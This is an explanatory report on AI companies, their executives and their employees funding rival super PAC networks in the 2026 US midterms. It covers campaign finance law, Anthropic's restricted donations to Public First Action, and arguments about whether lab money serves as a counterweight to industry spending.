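# AI company money on the pro-regulation side of US elections, and the independence of AI safety advocacy

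## The two political networks and how their money may be used

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, two networks of political groups spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence how Congress regulates artificial intelligence. AI companies, their executives and their investors supplied much of the money on both sides. Leading the Future wants light rules set at the federal level, while Public First wants stricter rules. Public First's best-known donor is Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and gave the network's nonprofit $40 million in 2026.

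Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the rules Public First argues for would apply to it. It is the only frontier lab known to have given as a company on the pro-regulation side, though employees of OpenAI and Google have given as individuals. A group that argues for regulating AI companies may lose credibility by taking an AI company's money, depending on whether the funder shapes what the group says and whether voters and officials care who paid. What the spending achieved also matters, since a group might accept some loss of trust in exchange for winning. Campaign finance law has to be considered first because it determines how each dollar could be used.

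### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported that it would back friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its two leaders are Josh Vlasto, who used to work for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who runs the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. The network has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. In October 2026 another super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads in favor of data centers.

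Leading the Future has few donors. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, lists $50.3 million in receipts from August 15 to December 31, 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. The form lists the same $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz twice, once under the firm and once split between its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so some news reports credit the firm and others credit the two men.

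*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, from Axios, reports that the firm and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. By the autumn, the lead super PAC had raised a total of $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter by Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics. Nearly all of it came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. The 2025 filing does not list OpenAI as a donor, and Brockman has said he gave in a personal capacity.

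Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI that would override state laws, which is known as preemption. Vlasto and Moffatt argue that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Congress had already rejected preemption in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and the Senate removed it after objections from both parties. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium.

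Vlasto denies that the group opposes state laws as such. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), he pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. But the group supports the final version, in which legislators weakened the reporting duties and cut the penalties at Governor Kathy Hochul's urging. It spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress who had pushed for the stronger bill. So the group accepts some regulation, including some state regulation, and the dispute is over how much.

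Its method comes from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a model in which an industry collects a very large sum, uses it to punish candidates who favor rules the industry dislikes, and spends on allies or possible allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. A few such defeats can affect politicians the group never targets, because they fear being next. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins (digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). CNBC presents that law as a result of the spending, though the order of events alone cannot prove it. The two operations also overlap in people and money. Vlasto is a spokesman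 and strategist for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors.

Fairshake's reputation rests partly on a win rate that includes many safe races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes a "back the winners" strategy in which the group spreads small sums over races its candidates will win anyway, then advertises the win rate. Fairshake claimed a rate of 91% for 2024, and a spokesman reported 86 wins in 93 races for 2026. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, and that about half of its $154.5 million had backed losers. Brown returned to the Senate that November, after the industry had spent $64 million to keep him out. A win rate from either of the AI networks is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the races were competitive.

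### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, founded Public First some months after Leading the Future started. Its stated purpose was to counter Leading the Future. The network consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The third super PAC, also called Public First, works with both parties and passes money to the other two.

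The network backs candidates who favor AI safety rules and transparency from AI developers. It has fought preemption, but Carson does not reject the idea outright. He told CNBC that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach," preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." Leading the Future also accepts some guardrails, and both groups want to protect children online. They disagree mostly about how much federal protection the public should get before states lose the power to write their own rules.

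These are the largest AI networks in federal races. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC backed by tech workers, campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for it. Meta has also funded its own super PACs, which work on AI policy in Texas and California.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and company PACs

Super PACs date from 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that companies may spend without limit on election messages if they act independently of candidates. An appeals court then extended the reasoning to groups that pool money for such messages. Individuals, companies, unions and nonprofits may give a super PAC any amount, but foreign nationals and companies with federal contracts may not give. Super PACs must report to the FEC the name of every donor who gives more than $200 in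 a year. They can pay for ads, mailers and texts that openly ask for a vote, but they cannot give money to candidates.

Those reports don't always show who originally gave the money or who was ultimately paid. If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit but usually not the nonprofit's own donors. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in this way between April and June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint against Think Big and American Mission. It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies, and that this concealed the firms that made the ads, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint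 Says* (2026).

Public First Action and Build American AI are both 501(c)(4) organizations, named after the section of the tax code that covers "social welfare" groups. Anyone, including a company, may give any amount to such a group. The group may lobby and run public campaigns without limit, and it may do some election work as long as that is not its primary activity. No statute defines "primary" as a percentage, but many lawyers advise these groups to keep election work below half of their spending. The group must report its total income in a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but it need not name its donors publicly. Its election spending is called dark money, meaning election spending whose original donors are not publicly named. Donors can choose to identify themselves, as Anthropic did.

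Federal law forbids a company to give its own money to a candidate for Congress, but the company may set up a PAC, pay its running costs and invite contributions from shareholders and staff, chiefly managers and executives. Each person may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC must name those who give more than $200. An established PAC can give a candidate $5,000 for the primary and another $5,000 for the general election. These sums are very small next to a super PAC's budget, but they go directly to the candidate's campaign, which a super PAC may not fund.

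### Issue ads and calls to vote

An issue ad promotes a policy, or praises or criticizes an official, without telling people how to vote. An ad that asks viewers to call a senator and thank her for protecting children from chatbots is an issue ad. If it ends with "vote for her in November," it becomes express advocacy. The FEC identifies express advocacy mainly by certain words, including "vote for," "elect," "support," "defeat" and "reject," according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. A nonprofit that avoids such wording can comment on a named candidate's AI record and usually needs to report nothing beyond its yearly tax return.

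An exception applies close to election day. A group that spends more than $10,000 on television or radio ads naming a federal candidate must report them to the FEC, whatever their wording, if they reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The rule does not cover online ads. The IRS considers an ad's timing and target as well as its wording, so an issue ad that complies with FEC rules can still count toward the limit on a nonprofit's election work.

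Ads that ask for votes may barely mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that American Mission ran in support of Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, before the March primary. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative." Its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China." American Mission spent about $372,000 to air the ad. Viewers could have watched it without learning that the AI industry had paid for it, or why.

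### The federal contractor ban

Companies that sell to the federal government face a stricter rule. Section 30119 of title 52 of the US Code bars federal contractors from making or promising, "directly or indirectly," a contribution to a political party, committee or candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose or use." The ban covers contracts for services, goods or property that the government pays for with money appropriated by Congress. It runs from the start of contract negotiations until the work is finished or the talks end, whichever is later. The section also forbids anyone from knowingly asking a contractor for such a contribution.

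The ban on contributions from federal contractors covers gifts to super PACs, even though super PACs are independent of candidates. In 2017 the FEC fined Suffolk Construction, a Boston builder with federal contracts, $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton. A contractor's employees may still give their own money, its company PAC may operate as usual, and the FEC does not apply the ban to state and local elections.

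Whether a contractor may give to a nonprofit depends on the gift's purpose. It may pay a 501(c)(4) to teach the public about AI policy, but not to elect someone. The word "indirectly" also rules out a payment meant to pass through the nonprofit to a super PAC. A company can protect itself by making a restricted gift, which the recipient may use only for stated purposes. Anthropic attached such a condition, which keeps its money out of elections.

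### Money raised, promised and spent

Published totals for the two networks differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and ended the year with $70 million in cash. The lead super PAC's filing shows $50.3 million raised. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the network's combined cash at $49.6 million, based on filings. Build American AI, which does not report to the FEC, presumably held the other $20 million or so.

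Some of the larger gap may come from counting pledges as donations. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff in June 2026 that he had no plans to give more.

Public First Action said on June 30, 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The table compares each network's own claim with what its super PACs had reported.

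| What the figure counts | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the network's own account | over $140 million (April 2026) | over $80 million (June 30, 2026) | Axios; Axios |
| Raised by its super PACs | $75.8 million (July 2026) | $9.2 million (July 2026) | Citation Needed |
| Spent by its super PACs for or against candidates | $24.7 million (July 2026) | $20.8 million (July 2026) | Citation Needed |

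Public First's super PACs appear to have spent more than twice what they raised, probably because the count of money raised leaves out transfers from the nonprofit, such as the $10 million that went to Jobs and Democracy. If so, the network arguing for more transparency from AI companies gets most of its own money through a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The public can see a larger share of Leading the Future's money. By the end of June, Anthropic had given $20 million as a company, about a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised. Outsiders cannot check who gave most of the rest, or how many of those donors work at Anthropic.

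The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count. AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle as of November 5, 2026, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank.

### Actual and perceived independence

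A group has actual independence if it decides what to say and whom to support without being influenced by its funder's wishes. It has perceived independence if other people believe it does so. Evidence of actual independence comes from the group's decisions, especially those that went against the funder's interest. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived independence.

Leading the Future's relationship with Brockman is close to an example of a group being independent of a donor without being seen as independent. In May 2026 Brockman said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, so by his account it did not simply carry out his wishes. In June OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. OpenAI employees nonetheless criticized his donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. The example is limited because it relies on Brockman's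 own word and concerns only one of the group's two main funders.

Build American AI organizes "grassroots" campaigns against stricter AI rules and presents them as a sign of broad public support. Citation Needed lists the group as part of Leading the Future's network, and the group does not have to disclose its donors to the public. Someone who doesn't know about this connection could easily mistake one of its campaigns for a citizens' movement.

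## What Anthropic and its staff gave, and what the money could pay for

Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, $20 million, on February 12, 2026. The company wrote that the nonprofit would support public education about AI and work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities. These were transparency from the developers of the most capable models, a strong federal framework with no preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic added that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side and that Public First Action was "working to fill that gap." Anthropic did not mention any limit on how the group could spend the money.

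Bloomberg, the *Washington Post* and many other outlets assumed that Anthropic's gift was funding the super PACs through the nonprofit. That month, The Spokesman-Review reported that Public First was about to run ads for Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was seeking re-election. The newspaper noted that the group had not disclosed how much it had raised beyond Anthropic's $20 million.

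Anthropic corrected them in April, after Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, asked whether the gift complied with the federal contractor ban. A spokesperson replied that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" and had given it only to educate the public on AI policy and promote safe AI. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed the restriction, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

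The misunderstanding probably helped Public First. Transformer argued that the group looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future because a fast-growing company appeared to be behind it, and that this may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted stricter rules. It is not known whether Anthropic or Public First meant to leave that impression, but neither corrected it for two months.

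On July 21 Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million, and this time it put the restriction in the announcement. Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of "any candidate for federal, state, or local office." The April wording covered only federal elections, so it would have allowed Anthropic's money to pay for the Blackburn ads, because a governor's race is a state election. The July wording would rule that out if they counted as election ads. There is no sign that Anthropic's money paid for them. Only the gift agreement could show whether the restriction covered every office from the start, with the spokesperson mentioning only the part that answered a question about federal law, or whether Anthropic and the group widened it later.

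In the autumn, some accounts still did not distinguish Anthropic's restricted gifts from its chief executive's personal one. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) included Anthropic among donors that had together given more than $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates" who would advance their policies. Sledge did make the distinction a month later.

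### How the contractor ban applied to Anthropic and Perplexity

Anthropic did not explain the restriction in its April statement, but it had reason to worry about the ban. It had held a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics* (Oramas, 2026) reports that the department cancelled the contract in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude in autonomous weapons. The department also designated the company a "supply chain risk," which Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported in March, some weeks after the first gift. So Anthropic was probably still a contractor on February 12, and an unrestricted gift of $20 million to a nonprofit that funds super PACs could have broken the law. The FEC fined Suffolk Construction in 2017 for a gift a hundredth of that size.

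By July, Anthropic's Defense Department contract was gone, so whether the ban still applied depended on what other federal business the company had or was seeking. Even if it did, the ban would not explain the whole restriction, because the July wording also rules out state and local races, which the ban does not cover. Anthropic may have wanted one simple rule, or to keep company money out of candidate elections altogether.

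Perplexity is also a government contractor, but it gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported. The FEC has previously allowed a company to give even though its affiliate held federal contracts, provided that the two were truly separate and the donor had enough money from other sources. Establishing whether Perplex AI meets that standard would take an investigation. If it does, Perplexity's money can pay for ads that ask for votes, unlike Anthropic's much larger gifts.

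### Personal gifts from lab employees

On May 4 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections. Five other employees gave a total of about $2.15 million, nearly all of it within four days in June. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike on June 8, $250,000 from Nicholas Joseph on June 10 and $500,000 from Shauna Kravec on June 11. Adam Jermyn gave $5,000 later that month.

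On June 12 the super PAC transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Public First has reported no election ads of its own. Jobs and Democracy has reported spending $18.5 million, including $15 million to support Alex Bores in New York's June primary. Much of the personal money from Anthropic's staff therefore seems to have gone toward electing one candidate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also traced the money along this route.

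Employees of other labs gave to the same super PACs. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000. Todor Markov, whose employer the filings list as Meta, gave $50,000 to each of the party super PACs. In a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brad Carson said the group had also received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Still, Anthropic employees, including Amodei, gave roughly $3.4 million of the about $4.3 million that the three super PACs had reported from individuals by September 30.

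Staff also gave directly to campaigns, where the limit is $7,000 per candidate for the primary and general elections combined. Dozens of Anthropic employees gave the full amount. Bores received $263,000 from them. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's AI transparency law, received $202,000 for his congressional campaign, and Manny Rutinel, a Democrat running for a House seat in Colorado, received $192,000. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at the company, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, another super PAC that supported Bores. All these gifts, together with those to the Public First network and the company's own PAC, total $5.29 million, according to *Anthropic*, the page on the company in Transformer's tracker.

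That figure leaves out gifts to groups with no particular interest in AI. For example, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026).

Google employees gave campaigns much less, about $274,000 by Transformer's count, with Wiener and Bores again receiving the most. OpenAI staff had given those two candidates about $103,000 by June, according to Transformer's *OpenAI*. Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future was more than a hundred times that amount. Other lab workers gave to Guardrails Alliance, whose super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million by October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

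An employee's gift does not show what the employer wants. A researcher who gives $7,000 to a candidate may disagree with the company's policy team, and OpenAI staff have given to the side opposing the one that their president, Brockman, supports. A chief executive's money is harder to separate from the company's. Amodei's $1 million was legally his own, as Brockman's $12.5 million was, but Anthropic, which Amodei runs, gave $40 million to the same network's nonprofit. Voters who hear of both gifts may see little difference between them.

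### AnthroPAC

Anthropic registered a company PAC, AnthroPAC, on April 3, 2026. Employees fund it voluntarily, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it would support both parties. By October 14 it had raised $403,937 and given $198,250 to candidates, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026).

AnthroPAC's recipients suggest that it is an ordinary corporate PAC, the kind a company uses to build relationships with lawmakers. It gave $104,000 to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats, most of them sitting members of Congress. It also gave $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns. It gave nothing to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel, the candidates who received the most from Anthropic's employees as individuals. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) records that it gave $2,500 to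 Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom Guardrails Alliance was working to defeat. On this evidence, AnthroPAC did not choose its recipients by how strictly they wanted to regulate AI.

### Money from unnamed donors

Named donors supplied only a small part of what the Public First super PACs spent. In April, Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million had come from donors the public cannot identify. Filings showed that the nonprofit Public First Action had transferred about that much to the three super PACs by the end of March. Its only known donor was Anthropic, whose money could not be used in federal elections under the restriction. Transformer thinks the group should name the other donors.

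Filings through September 30 raise that minimum to about $24.3 million. By then, Public First Action had sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Transformer's tracker, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). It had also sent $1 million to the Public First super PAC. The three super PACs together raised about $29.7 million from outside the group. That total excludes $4.35 million that the Public First super PAC passed to the other two, because gifts such as Amodei's would otherwise be counted twice. About four-fifths of the three super PACs' money therefore came through Public First Action from donors it has not named. The next reports, which cover the last weeks of the campaign, were due on December 3 and will probably raise the total.

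The calculation assumes that Public First Action obeyed the restriction, which outsiders cannot check. It also rules out only Anthropic itself as a source, so some of the $24.3 million may have come from the company's employees.

At the end of June, Anthropic accounted for about a quarter of what Public First Action told Axios it had raised, and the second gift brings the company's share to 40% at most. Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic," but the known totals do not support "chiefly." Anthropic is the largest known donor and may be the largest overall.

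The table sets out the main sums, most of them as of September or October 2026.

| Who gave | Recipient | Amount | Can the money go to elections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic as a company | Public First Action | $40 million | No |
| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| Other Anthropic employees | The network's three super PACs | $2.36 million | Yes |
| An Anthropic employee | Dream NYC | $790,000 | Yes |
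| Anthropic employees | Candidates' campaigns | about $780,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC | $404,000 | Yes, mainly as gifts to candidates and parties |
| Unnamed donors, through Public First Action | The network's three super PACs | $24.3 million | Yes |

### Why the restriction does not fully separate the money

The restriction applies to Anthropic's money but not to other donors' money. Public First Action can use the restricted gifts to pay for staff, polls and issue ads, and then give the super PACs the unrestricted money it would otherwise have spent on those costs.

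How much money this frees depends on what the group would otherwise have done. If it would have run the same education campaign with other donors' money, Anthropic's $20 million frees $20 million for elections. If it would have run no such campaign, the gift frees nothing. The dates of the early transfers may be a sign that the gift did free some money. Public First Action sent $5.5 million to its super PACs between February 17 and 24, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its gift. But the first primaries were in early March, and the group may have planned to send the money then anyway.

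Money a 501(c)(4) spends on education also increases the amount it may spend on elections, because the limit on its election work compares political spending with all spending. Money the group passes to a super PAC counts toward that limit.

Suppose, using round numbers close to the real ones, that a nonprofit receives $60 million from various donors, spends all of it, and must keep political work under half of its spending. Its limit for political work is $30 million. If a company then gives $40 million that may not go to elections, total spending rises to $100 million and the limit rises to $50 million. The group can pay for all $50 million of political work with the other donors' money, and spend their remaining $10 million and the company's $40 million on education and lobbying. It has followed the company's restriction, and it can spend $20 million more on elections than it could without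 the company's gift.

If *U* is the group's unrestricted money, *R* its restricted money and *s* the share of its spending that may be political, the most it can spend on elections is the smaller of *U* and *s* × (*U* + *R*). When *s* is one half, each restricted dollar raises this limit by 50 cents until *R* equals *U*. At that point the group can spend all of its unrestricted money on elections, and more restricted money would not raise the limit.

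The higher ceiling matters only to a group that wants to spend more on elections than the lower one allows. Public First Action may not have needed it, because the $24.3 million it sent to its super PACs is less than the $30 million that $60 million from other donors would allow. Any election ads it ran in its own name would also count toward the ceiling, though. But the ceiling depends on what a group spends, and Public First Action may not have spent all it raised. If it spent only $40 million of other donors' money in 2026, its ceiling without Anthropic would have been $20 million, and it would have needed Anthropic's gifts to send its super PACs $24.3 million.

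The "half" in this calculation is a convention. The tax code requires these groups to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, which under an IRS regulation means "primarily." Transformer warns that Public First Action might have to stay well below half. In 2013 the IRS offered faster approval to applicants that promised to keep political work under 40% of their spending and time, and some lawyers treat 40% as the safer limit. At that level, the ceilings in the example fall to $24 million without the restricted gift and $40 million with it. The lower figure is slightly less than Public First Action had sent its super PACs by the end of September, so a cautious group in its position would have needed the extra room for political spending that Anthropic's money gave it. Its 2026 tax return should show how much it spent on political work, and so whether the ceiling mattered.

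### The Gottheimer ad and other uses of restricted money

Money that is not allowed to be used to influence an election can still pay for some ads about candidates. In the spring of 2026, Public First Action ran ads saying "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer." They asked voters to call Gottheimer, a Democrat, and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." Because the ads did not tell anyone how to vote, they pass the FEC's usual test for issue ads. Transformer notes that they do not necessarily count as political activity for the IRS either. Jobs and Democracy has reported no election spending on Gottheimer, which is consistent with Public First Action having treated the ads as public education.

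Anthropic's gift could therefore have paid for the campaign, though it is not known whether it did. A New Jersey voter who saw the ad might well have thought better of Gottheimer afterward, which could help him win votes whatever the ad's legal category. Whether such an ad complies with the restriction depends on what "influence" means in the gift agreement. The ad is clearly allowed if the word means asking for votes, but it is hard to justify if the word covers any message likely to improve a candidate's chances. The IRS's approach is somewhere between the two. The agency considers an ad's timing, its audience and whether it concerns a decision the official is about to make, so the same ad would be harder to defend in October than in April.

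Other projects name no candidate. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that Public First Action launched a $15 million effort on July 17 to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. Four days later, Anthropic announced its second gift, of $20 million. The project is close to the purpose Anthropic stated for its money, and the gift was large enough to cover all of it. The three super PACs had only about $2 million in cash between them at the end of June, according to Axios. Anthropic's money could not go to them, but it could pay for the conservative project and leave Public First Action more of its other donors' money to send them.

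## The case for lab money as a counterweight

People who welcome AI company money on the pro-regulation side see it mainly as protection for legislators. In the autumn of 2025, Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million, and no group of similar size opposed it. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the group's stated mission as opposing policies that "stifle innovation" and "those who support that agenda." Members of Congress who expect to be attacked for backing AI rules can avoid it by leaving the subject alone. Supporters argue that promising to defend these members changes what they expect, possibly even if the defending group has less money than the attacker. They add that few people outside the AI companies had both the money and a reason to make that promise.

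Brad Carson describes Public First's purpose similarly. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he said he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they took up AI policy. In June 2026 he promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," Axios reported. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the super PAC side of the network. He told Transformer that the industry's political spending worried him, that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him, and that he wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can."

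Anthropic gave a similar reason in February, writing that there were "few organized efforts" to mobilize people who understood the stakes and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines." It denied that it was buying rules for its own benefit, arguing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It wanted transparency rules to cover only the developers of the most powerful models, which would spare smaller firms.

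By July Anthropic was asking not only for transparency but also for independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties to enforce safe practices, and government power to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but these proposals are specific enough to compare with its interests, since a power to block deployment would apply to Claude, the product Anthropic sells.

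### Deterring legislators

The counterweight argument assumes that political spending is aimed mainly at politicians and less at voters. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs are closing in on the almonds*, a blog post from the autumn of 2025, gives the example of AIPAC, a pro-Israel group that has spent so heavily against a few critics that others now avoid provoking it. Fairshake's ads against Katie Porter worked the same way. They never mentioned crypto, and attacked her on whatever focus groups found most damaging. Other politicians could understand why she had become a target even if voters disagreed with the crypto industry or didn't know it was involved.

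*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, sees both AI networks' spending as partly "about sending a signal to other politicians." Leading the Future is signaling that anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First is signaling that anyone who pushes AI rules will have support.

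A threat like this can work while most of the money goes unspent. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models such threats to explain why industries give so little compared with what they gain. The US sugar program was worth over $1 billion to the sugar industry in 1998, yet the industry's PACs contributed only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle.

In the model, an interest group's offer to one candidate depends on what both candidates do. Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and warns that it will give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would cost her the $2,000 and give her opponent $10,000, so the gift buys as much support as $12,000 would without the threat. The weaker candidate also has a reason to support the group, because if he refuses, his opponent gets $10,000 instead of $2,000. The group therefore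 gets $8,000 worth of support from him without paying him anything.

Chamon and Kaplan found patterns that fit the model in US House elections from 1984 to 1990. Groups that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to likely winners. These were direct contributions, which the law caps. Chamon and Kaplan argue that tighter caps weaken the threat. This suggests that super PACs, which have no cap, can make stronger threats than those groups could.

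Leading the Future said it had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026. That would pay for eight or nine campaigns the size of the one it ran against Alex Bores, but no legislator could rule out being a target.

### What a defender changes

Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one interest group, but a defender is easy to add. Let *m* be the votes a candidate would lose to an attack, *v* the votes she gains by siding with voters who dislike the group's policy, and *d* the votes a defender's money would win back. She has a reason to give in to the group when *m* is greater than *v*, but a defender raises that threshold to *v* + *d*. If an attack would lose her five points and her support for AI rules gains her two, a defense that wins back three is enough, so the defender does not have to match the attacker when voters favor the rules.

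*Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a post by the blogger danieleth, gives further reasons why a smaller sum might be enough. It appeared soon after the *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Public First planned to spend $50 million to $100 million. The blogger argued that the first money spent in a primary is worth more than later money, because it makes a candidate's name known, while later money tries to persuade people who already know it. He also expected Public First to surprise politicians more than its opponent, Leading the Future, did. Politicians had always known that AI companies could spend heavily on elections, so Leading the Future confirmed an old worry, but they had not expected a well-funded group on the other side.

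The evidence that legislators became less afraid comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules, said Leading the Future had entered the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear. Carson called Bores's loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," because it had shown how much money his side could raise. Kovacevich replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." A legislator could draw the opposite lesson, since super PACs that favor AI rules spent more than $18 million on ads for Bores and he still lost.

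A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. This is better evidence because it concerns what the attacker planned to do. Later spending was consistent with that plan. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. But the observers he interviewed thought the industry had noticed how unpopular it was, which could have led the super PACs to pull back even if no one had defended the candidates they attacked. Carson told CNBC in July that he had seen more AI bills and more discussion of them in Congress, but worry about powerful new models such as Anthropic's own Mythos could also explain that.

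### Who else could have paid

In 2025, little other money was available to defend legislators. Encode started a California PAC in July, and it had about $120,000 by late September, according to *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025). An Astral Codex Ten post partly attributed this weakness to the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose associates had led earlier political work on AI safety. The post suggested that a thousand committed people giving $7,000 each could raise $7 million for candidates, which would have been useful but small compared with Leading the Future's budget. The other large AI companies were unlikely to help. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* described Anthropic as an outlier whose peers had backed the opposing PACs.

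The claim is harder to defend for 2026. By the end of June, donors other than Anthropic as a company had given Public First Action at least $60 million, based on the group's own total. Other groups joined in, including Tomorrow Together, a new pro-safety PAC that announced $4 million in spending in October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Some of the unnamed donors may have made their money at AI companies, so Public First may still have needed people from the labs, but it is less clear that it needed a lab's corporate money.

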